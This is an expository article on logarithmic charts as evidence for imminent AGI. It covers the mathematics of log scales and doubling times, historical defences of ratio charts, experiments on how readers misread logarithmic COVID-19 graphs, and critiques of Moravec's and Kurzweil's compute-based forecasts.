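# Logarithmic trend charts and counting orders of magnitude as arguments for imminent AGI

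## What a logarithmic chart shows

On a logarithmic chart, each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same number. The gridlines might be labeled 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, instead of 100, 200 and 300 as on an ordinary chart. Engineers, economists and biologists have drawn such charts for more than a century, and in the 2020s they became common in arguments that artificial general intelligence is near. People making this argument usually take a quantity connected with AI progress that has followed a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart for several years. They then extend the line to find the date when it reaches a level they take to mean human-level ability. In the best-known version, the 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner counts the orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, that AI has gained and that he expects it to gain.

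*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has no agreed definition, but most writers mean a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, that is, to adjust it to fit its data. It is measured in *FLOPs*, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's prediction error to its compute, size or quantity of training data.

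### One series on two axes

A hypothetical quantity is 1 in the first year, 10 in the second, 100 in the third and 1,000 in the fourth. On an ordinary axis ten centimetres tall that runs from 0 to 1,000, the first point sits a tenth of a millimetre above the bottom, the second a millimetre, the third a centimetre, and the fourth at the top. The line looks almost flat for two years and then rises steeply. That impression is correct in absolute terms, since 900 of the 999 units gained arrive in the last year.

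On a logarithmic axis of the same height, running from 1 to 1,000, the same four numbers sit at 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10 centimetres and form a straight line. The line shows steady tenfold growth, which could not be read off the ordinary chart because two of its points were squashed against the bottom. The increase of 900 units in the last year now takes up the same height as the increase of 9 units in the first.

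Brinton (1939) explains in *Graphic Presentation*, a handbook of charts, that on a ratio (logarithmic) scale the distance from 1 to 2 equals the distance from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 8. Halving any value therefore lowers its point by the same distance, which is one centimetre in the invented series. On the ordinary chart, halving the last value lowers its point by five centimetres, while halving the second value lowers its point by half a millimetre.

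A logarithmic axis also has no zero. Each step down divides the value by ten, to 0.1, 0.01 and so on without end, so the designer has to choose where the chart's bottom edge falls. A point's height above that edge is therefore meaningless by itself, and only the vertical distance between points is informative.

### Slope, ratios and doubling time

The base-ten logarithm of a number is the exponent to which ten must be raised to give that number, so log 100 is 2, log 1,000 is 3 and log 2 is about 0.301. A logarithmic chart puts each value at a height proportional to its logarithm. Because log *a* − log *b* = log (*a*/*b*), equal vertical distances on the chart represent equal ratios between values.

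Suppose a quantity starts at *N*₀ and multiplies by *g* every year. After *t* years it has reached

*N* = *N*₀ × *g*ᵗ

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

log *N* = log *N*₀ + *t* × log *g*.

This is the equation of a straight line that starts at log *N*₀ and rises by log *g* each year. Constant percentage growth therefore always plots as a straight line, and the slope is the growth rate. With base-ten logarithms, the slope is in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year.

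The doubling time follows in one step. A quantity has doubled when its logarithm has risen by log 2, or 0.301, so

doubling time in years = 0.301 / (OOMs per year).

A quantity that grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year is multiplied by the square root of ten, or about 3.16, each year. It doubles every 0.301 / 0.5 = 0.602 years, or about 7.2 months. Half an order of magnitude is well below a factor of five, which is about 0.7 OOMs.

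Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the inputs and outputs of AI development, states its growth rates in all three ways. The formula reproduces its figures:

| Quantity | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI chips per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 0.17 | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 months |
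| The worked example above | 3.16× | 0.50 | 7.2 months |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months |

When growth factors multiply each other, their combined effect can be found by adding their orders of magnitude (OOMs). If a developer uses ten times as many chips (1 OOM) and runs them for 3.16 times as long (0.5 OOMs), the training run becomes about 32 times as large (1.5 OOMs). This makes OOMs convenient for combining several sources of progress into a single forecast. The addition is valid only if the factors multiply each other, and whether they do in AI can't be determined by arithmetic alone.

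Small differences in slope also grow into large differences in quantity. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth of training compute is 4 to 6 times a year. Over five years, compute would grow by a factor of about 1,000 at the low end and nearly 7,800 at the high end. On a logarithmic chart, the two lines end less than one order of magnitude apart.

Multiples and OOMs describe growth this fast more clearly than percentages do, because different methods of calculating a growth rate give very different percentages. The statistician Ronald Fisher (1925), in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, measured relative growth by the slope of the natural logarithm, which uses base 2.718 instead of ten. He warned that the "simple interest" method, which divides the increase by the starting value, goes badly wrong when the increases are large. A quantity that grows fivefold in a year has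 risen 400% by simple interest, but its relative growth rate by Fisher's method is 161% a year.

### Semi-log and log-log charts

The charts described so far are *semi-log* charts, with one logarithmic axis and an ordinary time axis. On a *log-log* chart, both axes are logarithmic, and a straight line has a different meaning.

A straight line on a semi-log chart shows exponential growth, in which each year multiplies the quantity by a fixed number. On a log-log chart, it shows a *power law*, *y* = *a* × *x*ᵏ, in which each doubling of *x* multiplies *y* by a fixed number. Taking logarithms gives log *y* = log *a* + *k* × log *x*, so the slope is the exponent *k* rather than a rate per year.

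Power-law and exponential growth can look alike for a while and then diverge widely. The power law *x*³ and the exponential 2ˣ are nearly equal at *x* = 10, at 1,000 and 1,024. At *x* = 20 the power law has reached 8,000 and the exponential just over a million, and at *x* = 30 they have reached 27,000 and about a billion. On a semi-log chart, the exponential rises about three orders of magnitude with every ten units of *x*, while the power law rises 0.9 from 10 to 20, then 0.5 from 20 to 30, and keeps flattening.

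Both kinds of chart appear in arguments about AGI. A chart of training compute by year is semi-log. A scaling law is a power law, so it belongs on a log-log chart, with compute on the horizontal axis and prediction error on the vertical. A steep straight line on the first can accompany a very shallow straight line on the second. In an invented scaling law where error is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, ten times the compute cuts the error by 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the compute. If compute grows at 0.7 OOMs a year, it doubles every five months, but the error falls by less than 8% a year and takes about eight and a half years to halve.

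### The case for the logarithmic axis

Some data can be read only on a logarithmic chart. The earliest model in Epoch AI's list, a small vision network from the University of Montreal in May 2010, took 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run on its 2026 list, for xAI's language model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 1.4 trillion times as much. On an ordinary axis ten centimetres tall with Grok 4 at the top, the Montreal network would sit less than a thousandth of an atom's width above the bottom, and every model with under a hundredth of Grok 4's compute would lie within a millimetre of the bottom. A logarithmic axis gives each of the twelve orders of magnitude the same height.

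The older argument for the logarithmic axis, and I think the better one, concerns growth rates.

*How to Make and Use Graphic Charts* (Haskell, 1919) gives the usual textbook example, taken from a magazine article. One investor starts with $1 in 1870 and another with $6, and both double their money every ten years. By 1910 they have $16 and $96. On ordinary paper the larger investment seems to pull far ahead, as the gap widens from $5 to $80. On semi-log paper both lines are straight, and they are parallel because the larger sum is always six times the smaller.

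Haskell also reprints figures from American railway accident reports. In the third quarter of 1904, the number of passengers killed in train accidents rose from 23 to 228, and the number injured from 1,134 to 2,154. On an ordinary axis, the rise in injuries is five times as tall as the rise in deaths. On a logarithmic axis, deaths rise by about an order of magnitude and injuries by little more than a quarter of one. A safety inspector surely needed to notice that deaths had risen more in proportion. Brinton (1914), in *Graphic Methods for Presenting Facts*, made the same point about railway stores, where changes in an account averaging $60,000 could go unnoticed on an ordinary axis beside one averaging $1,100,000.

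In June 1917 the economist Irving Fisher published an early and full defence of the logarithmic chart, which he named the "ratio chart". He called the ordinary graph a "difference chart" and objected that it misrepresents relative growth. On a difference chart, an inch added to a nose looks as large as an inch added to the Washington Monument. A rising straight line looks like steady growth, but the percentage gain shrinks every year because the same amount is added to a larger base. Fisher wanted a chart that showed proportional change correctly and that people could use without knowing what a logarithm was. Wyler's *Die statistische Verhältniskurve* (1917) set out his reasoning for German readers the same year.

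Woodruff (1939), in *An Analysis of Insect Growth Curves*, plotted a growing cockroach's weight on both ordinary and logarithmic scales. The ordinary curve steepens with age, and entomologists had concluded from similar curves that insects grow slowly at first and fastest near the end. The logarithmic chart shows instead that the cockroach's proportional growth is fastest early in life and then slows.

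Woodruff also recommended the ratio chart for forecasting, since a reader who can see the growth rate can extend the line. He thought such forecasts would be fairly accurate but offered no test of them, and extending the early part of his own cockroach's growth curve in a straight line would predict far too large an insect. Ronald Fisher was more guarded about charts in general. "Diagrams prove nothing", he wrote, though he valued them for suggesting tests. His example was a baby who gained about 1.66 ounces a day. Its weight followed a nearly straight line on an ordinary axis but a curve on a logarithmic one, so a reader of the logarithmic chart could rule out constant percentage growth at a glance.

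### What a logarithmic axis makes hard to see

Three things suffer on a logarithmic axis: absolute size, scatter around the line, and the early part of a bend.

Wyler thought that a chart that shows ratios must give up showing absolute amounts. In his own data, Switzerland's foreign population grew by more people between 1900 and 1910 than in any earlier period he plotted, but on the ratio chart that decade looks less impressive than the 1850s. With AI, the amounts are often money. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training is growing 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would be followed four years later by one that costs $15 billion, and the line on the chart would continue at the same slope. Wyler printed the ordinary chart beside the ratio chart every time. The American standards manual of 1938, which Brinton excerpts, likewise suggests companion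 charts for anyone who wants the complete picture.

A logarithmic chart makes scatter look smaller because a large error in the quantity becomes a small distance on the page. On a chart twelve centimetres tall that covers twelve orders of magnitude, a value that is wrong by a factor of two is three millimetres from its correct position, about the width of a printed dot. Ronald Fisher liked logarithmic curves of survival by age partly because they mute small fluctuations, which he thought appropriate when the fluctuations come mainly from chance in sampling. This muting is less helpful when the scatter is evidence of how well anyone can predict the next point.

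The bend is the subtlest of the three, because the cockroach and the baby show that a logarithmic axis can be very good at exposing a falling growth rate. The difficulty comes when the chart covers a wide range and the slowdown has only begun. Consider a logistic curve, or S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Let it start at 1, grow almost tenfold a year, and have a ceiling of 10,000:

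| Year | Pure tenfold growth | Logistic curve | Gap in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.99 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 100 | 99 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 909 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 9,091 | 1.04 |

On an axis ten centimetres tall that runs from 1 to 10,000, the logistic curve in year 3 lies one millimetre below the straight line. A year later it has completed half of its total growth but is still less than eight millimetres below the line. Ordinary scatter in real data could easily hide a gap of that size. Changes of slope are also harder to notice when a line is nearly vertical or nearly flat, so Ronald Fisher advised choosing scales that put the line at roughly equal angles to both axes.

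## How people read logarithmic charts

Irving Fisher expected readers to take to the ratio chart quickly, and wrote in 1917 that "when one is once accustomed to it, it never misleads." Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) quote him and disagree in *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*. News outlets were routinely printing logarithmic charts of the pandemic by 2020, which gave several research teams an opportunity to test how readers interpreted them.

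Proponents of logarithmic axes argue that people badly underestimate exponential growth and that showing it as a straight line corrects this. Critics argue that readers take equal heights for equal amounts, so a huge or doubtful jump looks like another small, orderly step. The experiments mostly support the proponents when the task is to continue a steady exponential, and the critics when the task is to judge how much something has grown.

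### The exponential growth bias

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity will become when it grows by a constant percentage. Wagenaar and Sagaria measured it in 1975 by asking people to continue series of the form *y* = *e*ᵇˣ, where each step multiplies the quantity by *e*ᵇ (*e* is about 2.718). *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that a simple model described the answers, in which people multiplied by a constant factor at each step, but the factor was close to *e*ᵝᵇ instead of *e*ᵇ, with β typically below 0.2.

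On a logarithmic chart, β is the share of the true slope that a person intuitively expects. Suppose a quantity grows by half an order of magnitude a year. Someone with a β of 0.2 expects it to grow by a tenth of an order of magnitude, which is 26% a year instead of 216%. After five years the quantity is about 316 times as large, but this person expects it to have roughly tripled.

The size of the error depends on how the numbers are presented. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar found that people did considerably better with a decreasing series than with an increasing one. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), Schonger and Sele told one group that a disease was growing by 26% a day and another that it was doubling every three days, which is almost exactly the same rate. The correct forecast was close to a million cases for both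 groups, but the median answer was 15,000 in the first and 256,000 in the second. Since wording made such a difference, switching to a logarithmic axis might plausibly help too.

### Reading amounts off the chart

In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) tested 95 Lithuanian undergraduates, about half in computer science and half in foreign languages. Each student saw invented COVID-19 case counts for three countries, on either an ordinary or a logarithmic axis. One question was about a point halfway between the gridlines for 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic chart. The point's value was about 316, half an order of magnitude above 100, so the correct option was 300. Many students who saw this chart chose 500, which would be roughly right on an ordinary axis.

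Another question was whether daily cases in Spain rose more between days 4 and 5 or between days 6 and 7. The later rise was larger, but 52% of the students with the logarithmic chart thought the two were equal, which is the mistake that critics of the logarithmic axis worry about.

Romano and colleagues found the same weakness in a much larger sample. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), they showed about 2,000 US residents the national death toll up to 18 April 2020 on either an ordinary or a logarithmic chart, and asked in which of two six-day periods deaths had risen more. They then asked a similar question about an invented infection, so that nobody could answer from memory of the news. Their regression results imply that about 92% of people with the ordinary chart got the second question right, against about 10% with the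 logarithmic one, which is far worse than guessing. Most people with the logarithmic chart probably picked the steeper stretch of the curve, where percentage growth was faster but there were fewer new infections.

A commenter on Romano and colleagues' article objected that the questions suited the ordinary axis because they were all about change over a short period. The logarithmic chart also had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000. Romano and colleagues conceded that other questions or a better-labeled chart might have helped the logarithmic group. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why so many of the Lithuanian students misread a single value.

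Scientists also misread logarithmic charts. *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (Menge, MacPherson and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of members of the Ecological Society of America that received 988 responses. On its overall measure, 93% of respondents read charts with ordinary axes correctly, compared with 56% for log-log charts. An earlier summary of the survey, *Log(arithms) are confusing, but we consume them like a band of beavers* (2017), gives results by question. On either type of axes, nearly everyone could tell whether a population of rabbits or chipmunks rose or fell with distance from the edge of its habitat. They had much more trouble judging how steeply it changed and whether the change was speeding up.

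| Question | Correct, ordinary axes | Correct, logarithmic axes | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the value halfway between two gridlines? | 86% | 42% | Melnik-Leroy and colleagues |
| When did daily cases rise more? | 95% | 42% | Melnik-Leroy and colleagues |
| Did the gap between two countries grow? | 93% | 54% | Melnik-Leroy and colleagues |
| In which period did deaths rise more? | 84% | 41% | Romano and colleagues |
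| Which population changes more steeply? | 86% | 32% | Menge and colleagues |
| Is the change speeding up, constant or slowing? | 91% | 30% | Menge and colleagues |

Readers also don't seem to notice when they misread a logarithmic chart. Romano's two groups were about equally confident in their answers. Duncan Menge reports in his essay *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!* that the ecologists' confidence with logarithms had no relationship to their understanding. A journal had rejected an earlier version of the ecologists' paper partly because a referee misread its logarithmic axes, thinking that distances of 1 to 100 metres ran from 10 to 10¹⁰⁰ metres.

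### Extending the line

People predict much better with a logarithmic axis. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues asked students whether cases in the Czech Republic were more likely to grow like those in Spain, which had a large outbreak, or Finland, which had a small one. With the logarithmic chart, 96% correctly chose Spain, compared with 60% with the ordinary chart. When students estimated the number for day 10, those with the ordinary chart guessed too low and those with the logarithmic chart guessed too high.

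In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of several invented epidemics and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. They explained logarithmic scales beforehand, and every volunteer used both logarithmic and ordinary charts. When cases grew by an average of 31% a day, estimates from the logarithmic charts were close to correct, while those from the ordinary charts were too low. Estimates from the logarithmic charts were also more accurate at 34%. At 36% to 38%, volunteers underestimated on both kinds of chart, and the logarithmic charts were clearly better only when compared with ordinary charts that had a very tall axis, which squeezed the early growth into the bottom of the chart.

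In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 participants extended straight-line trends precisely and with little bias, but underestimated exponential trends when the points were noisy. One explanation that fits their errors is that people sometimes mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic curve, which grows with the square of time. A logarithmic axis reduced the bias, presumably because exponential trends then appear as straight lines.

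In all three experiments, the researchers judged answers against invented data in which the epidemics kept growing exponentially. The results show that a logarithmic axis helps people extrapolate exponential growth, but not that a real trend will stay exponential.

Romano's participants had to forecast a real death toll, which stood at 39,014 on 18 April and was already flattening on the logarithmic chart. A week later it had risen 39%, to 54,256. People shown the ordinary chart had predicted 63,429 on average, a rise of 63%, and people shown the logarithmic chart had predicted 71,250, a rise of 83%. A logarithmic axis corrects people's tendency to underestimate steady growth, but here, where growth was slowing, it made their overestimates larger. Romano and colleagues suspect that the higher number at the top of the logarithmic axis raised the guesses.

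Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, also used real data, showing 266 online workers the case counts of four countries and asking for forecasts up to ten days ahead. Across both types of axis, 77% of the forecasts were too low. The logarithmic axis increased the average error by about 14,000 cases in the analysis they preferred, but had no significant effect in the analysis they had registered in advance. The two analyses differed in the same way in their second study, which used 403 workers and an invented exponential epidemic. They had a sensible reason for switching, because the registered analysis did not exclude wild guesses, but a result that depends on the choice of analysis is weak evidence against the logarithmic axis.

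In lecture slides, Dehaene (2025) describes experiments in which people who judge the trend of scattered points by eye behave as if they were using *Deming regression*, which allows for both horizontal and vertical errors. Ordinary least squares counts only vertical errors, which is appropriate on a time chart because the dates are known. Deming regression gives a steeper line, and the difference grows with the scatter. If the true trend on a logarithmic chart is half an order of magnitude a year, a line drawn 10% too steep gives a forecast nearly 80% too high after five years.

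### Worry and support for policy

The evidence that the axis changes opinions is much weaker. For *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020. One group saw Canada's cases on a linear axis, another on a logarithmic axis, and a control group saw no chart. All three groups gave essentially the same answers about whether they supported the stay-at-home instruction and when they expected people to return to work.

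This is inconclusive because 54% of respondents already gave confinement the maximum score of 10, which left little room for any chart to raise support. Sevi and colleagues add that the respondents may have seen so many charts in the news that they learned nothing from one more.

Romano and colleagues report that the axis did affect attitudes. People shown the ordinary chart worried more about the health crisis and wanted businesses to stay closed about two weeks longer, yet they were less supportive of closing them in the first place. But a direct comparison of the two groups shows no statistically significant difference in worry or policy views at the usual 5% level. The differences become significant only after adjusting for other variables, including how well people had understood the charts. Because the axis itself changed how well they understood, this adjustment could just as easily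 create a false difference as reveal a real one.

Ryan and Evers's preprint, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment* (2020), reports a more consistent pattern. People who saw logarithmic charts considered COVID-19 less dangerous, supported policies against it less and were less willing to take precautions. Beliefs about growth can affect policy views. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that people underestimated five days of recent growth by 45.7% on average, and that correcting this bias raised support for distancing. Changing the axis may be too weak a correction to have the same effect reliably.

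### Whether training helps

A little training can help a lot, at least for people with some mathematics. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues asked the students a round of questions, gave them two slides of explanation, and then asked the same questions again. Among those with the logarithmic chart, correct answers about the halfway point rose from 35% to 89% for computer scientists, but only from 50% to 58% for language students. Forecasts from the ordinary chart also improved. The correct forecast for day 10 was 640 cases, and the computer scientists' average rose from 414 to 615, while the language students' went from 282 to 406.

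All the students received the training, so there was no comparison group. The second set of charts also had extra labels and gridlines, which may explain some of the improvement.

Without such a reminder, a mathematical background helps less than one might expect. Before seeing the slides, the computer scientists were more confident than the language students but not significantly more accurate. *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024) tested 132 people on five chart designs for very wide ranges of values and found at most a weak link between performance and either numeracy or familiarity with logarithmic scales. Ryan and Evers did find a substantial link with numeracy in their invented epidemic. Each extra correct answer on a ten-question numeracy test was associated with an average forecasting error about 1,600 cases lower, while the logarithmic axis raised the error by about 900.

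Romano and colleagues recommend that news media use ordinary axes, or at least print both versions of a chart, as Wyler did in 1917. They considered testing the two versions side by side but chose to have larger groups of participants instead, so their experiment doesn't measure how well printing both works.

### From case counts to AI

Most of these experiments used deaths, infections or animals, which readers know how to count. A chart of AI progress may show FLOPs instead, and someone who correctly reads off a hundredfold increase may still have no idea how much it improves what AI can do. Some AI charts use more familiar units, such as the evaluator METR's widely shared chart of the length of tasks that models can complete. Applying the experiments to AI charts is therefore an inference, and it is safest where readers are doing the same task as in the experiments.

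An argument for imminent AGI usually asks the reader to extend a trend line and then judge how far its end is from where AI stands today. A logarithmic axis makes the first step easier, provided that growth continues at the same rate. The second step requires judging amounts, and about half or more of the people given logarithmic charts got questions of that kind wrong.

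## Earlier charts: Moravec, Kurzweil and the approach to a singularity

A chart of computing power needs a familiar level for comparison, because few people know how much a million instructions per second can do. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used brains. From the 1970s onward he estimated how much computing power would match a human brain, extended the price trend to the date when that much power would be affordable, and predicted human-level machines for that date. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took up the method and argued that computing was one example of an acceleration running through the whole history of life and technology. He thought this acceleration would lead to a *singularity*, a time when technology changes so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history, which he expects in 2045.

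### Brains as levels on a chart

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimates the brain's processing power from that of the retina. He reckons that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec puts it at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. By the same conversion, he puts a housefly at about 100 MIPS. He plots animals and machines on one chart, with processing power on one logarithmic axis and memory on the other.

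Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. The special chips in IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured the fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the match lends the estimate little support.

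A separate chart used 150 computers and calculators built between 1900 and 1997 to show how many MIPS $1,000 would buy. The amount rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. By Moravec's account, the doubling time then fell from two years to 18 months in the 1980s and to 12 months in the late 1990s.

Together, the two charts give a date when $1,000 would buy as much computing power as the brain has. In 1990, it bought about 1 MIPS, eight orders of magnitude (OOMs) short of the brain. If the amount doubles every two years, it reaches the brain's level by 2043. Doubling every 18 months moves the date to 2030, and doubling every year moves it to 2017. Moravec settled on the 2020s.

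The forecast date changes little with the estimate of the brain's computing power. If Moravec's estimate were ten times too low, the date would be only five years later at the 18-month doubling rate. A very rough guess about the brain can therefore produce a forecast that looks fairly precise.

Moravec's own dates nonetheless moved by decades, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004):

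| When he made the forecast | Brain, in operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| *Robot*, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's 1978 article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* argued that electronics could close a millionfold gap between computers and brains in ten years, and that machines might match human intelligence by the next decade.

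Over the whole period, Moravec's brain estimate rose by two OOMs, while the price he assumed for the machine fell by more than six, from billions of dollars to $1,000. Most of the delay therefore came from his falling expectations of what anyone would spend. By 1998 he thought it absurd to use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when "inexpensive original-model humans" were plentiful.

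Moravec also had to show that slow hardware had held AI back. From 1960 to 1990, he argued, AI researchers kept moving to cheaper machines as prices fell, so the typical AI program never had much more than 1 MIPS. After 1990 its computing power doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive long distances. In the peer commentary (IEET, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked which computer mattered. He argued that if progress depended on the median researcher's machine, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would speed it up. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power, which earlier AI researchers had hoped to do without.

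His general point has held up, since neural networks have become far more capable with more computing power. But a machine doesn't necessarily reach human level when its speed crosses the line marked "human". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) also compared estimates of the brain's processing power with hardware trends, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, but it treated creating the software as a separate question.

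### Five paradigms and an upward bend

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 machines across the twentieth century. The line begins with the machines that processed the 1890 US census. The machines span five *paradigms*, or ways of building a computer: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of these.

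Kurzweil accepted that every paradigm follows an S-curve and levels off as the method approaches its limits. But engineers then adopt another method with its own S-curve, and he argued that the successive curves join into one continuing exponential. This let him predict the end of Moore's law by 2019 without giving up his forecast of continued exponential growth. He expected three-dimensional chips, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

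Critics had objected that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as when rabbits in a new habitat run out of food. Kurzweil replied that each generation of technology supplies better tools for designing the next, and that computing would not approach the limits of matter and energy in this century. His reply establishes that there is room to grow, but not that the next paradigm will arrive on time, and four past transitions are a small sample for predicting that. A ten-year wait between paradigms would make only a slight kink in a century-long logarithmic chart, but it would delay the predicted outcome by ten years.

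The points on Kurzweil's chart curved upward even though the vertical axis was logarithmic, which means that the growth rate was itself rising. Moravec had noticed the same curve. Kurzweil gave doubling times of three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001.

Kurzweil called this *double exponential* growth and offered a small model to explain it. Let *V* be computing power per dollar, *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *N* the amount spent on computing. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that knowledge grows in proportion to *N* × *V*, the total amount of computing available. If spending is constant, then

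d*W*/d*t* = *k* × *W*

and both knowledge and computing power grow exponentially. If spending grows exponentially at a rate *r*, then

d*W*/d*t* = *k* × *e*ʳᵗ × *W*

and the natural logarithm of *W* grows like (*k*/*r*) × *e*ʳᵗ. On a logarithmic chart, that is itself an exponential curve. The formula Kurzweil prints as his solution is different, because its logarithm grows only with the square of time, but the equations he starts from do give a double exponential.

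The model's result depends on the assumption that *V* is proportional to *W*, so that each addition to knowledge improves computers as much as the last one did. Kurzweil considered this conservative because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. But if good ideas get harder to find, the same model can produce steady growth or a slowdown.

The curve he fitted to the data is

log₁₀ (calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4ˣ − 11

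where *x* is the number of centuries since 1900. The right-hand side is −5 in 1900, about 0 in 1950 and 9.4 in 2000, so the curve gains five OOMs in the first half of the century and more than nine in the second. For the brain, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. By 2049 it would buy as much as ten billion brains.

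The bend changes the earlier date only slightly but the later one a great deal. If growth had stayed at the curve's 2000 rate of about 0.25 OOMs a year, $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing around 2028 and ten billion brains' worth around 2068.

The physicist Theodore Modis disputed the upward bend in Kurzweil's curves in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He pointed out that Kurzweil obtained double exponentials only when he divided performance by price. In Modis's view, performance and price each follow their own S-curve, and the ratio of two S-curves can easily grow more slowly than a plain exponential. He also accused Kurzweil of mocking people who extend straight lines on ordinary graph paper and then doing the same on logarithmic paper.

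Other price data don't show a smooth bend either. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* describes an analysis by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in which MIPS per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years on average. Growth slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, then sped up to a tenfold rise every 3.5 years in the most recent period. Kurzweil was about right that computing power per dollar was doubling every year around 2000, but the growth rate seems to rise and fall, so there is little reason to expect it to keep rising.

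### The milestone chart

The singularity is a claim about all technology, and computer prices alone could not support it, so Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, added a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. On logarithmic axes, the chart shows how many years ago each milestone happened (horizontal) and how many years passed before the next one (vertical). Two billion years separate the origin of life from complex cells, and 14 years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil reads as continual acceleration.

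A list of events with no history in it at all gives the same line. Suppose that one event happened a billion years ago, one 100 million years ago, one 10 million years ago, and so on down to one year ago. Some of its entries are:

| Event, years ago | Next event, years ago | Years between them | Gap divided by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 900,000,000 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 900,000 | 0.9 |
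| 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |

Every gap is 0.9 times the age of the event, so the logarithm of the gap is always the logarithm of the age minus 0.046, and the points fall on a straight line on log-log axes.

The spacing of the events hardly affects the line. If each event is *r* times as old as the next, the gap between them is (1 − 1/*r*) times the older event's age. That is half the age for events at powers of two and 0.99 of the age for events at powers of a hundred, so the two lines lie only 0.3 OOMs apart on a chart that covers nine or more. Uneven lists look similar because the next event cannot happen later than the present, so no gap can be longer than the age of the event that starts it. A point falls more than one OOM below that limit only if the next event followed within a tenth of that age. To produce many such points, a list would need several separate milestones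 between, say, 1 billion and 950 million years ago.

People seldom make such lists. The 2006 blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, which derives this result, suggests that this is because someone writing today reduces the sixteenth century to "the Reformation" but lists radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons and the internet for the twentieth. A writer in 1600 would have found just as many events in the previous hundred years. The post fits a straight line to Modis's milestone data, and the line accounts for 70% of the variation (*R*² = 0.7). It acknowledges that human population growth may explain part of the more recent pattern.

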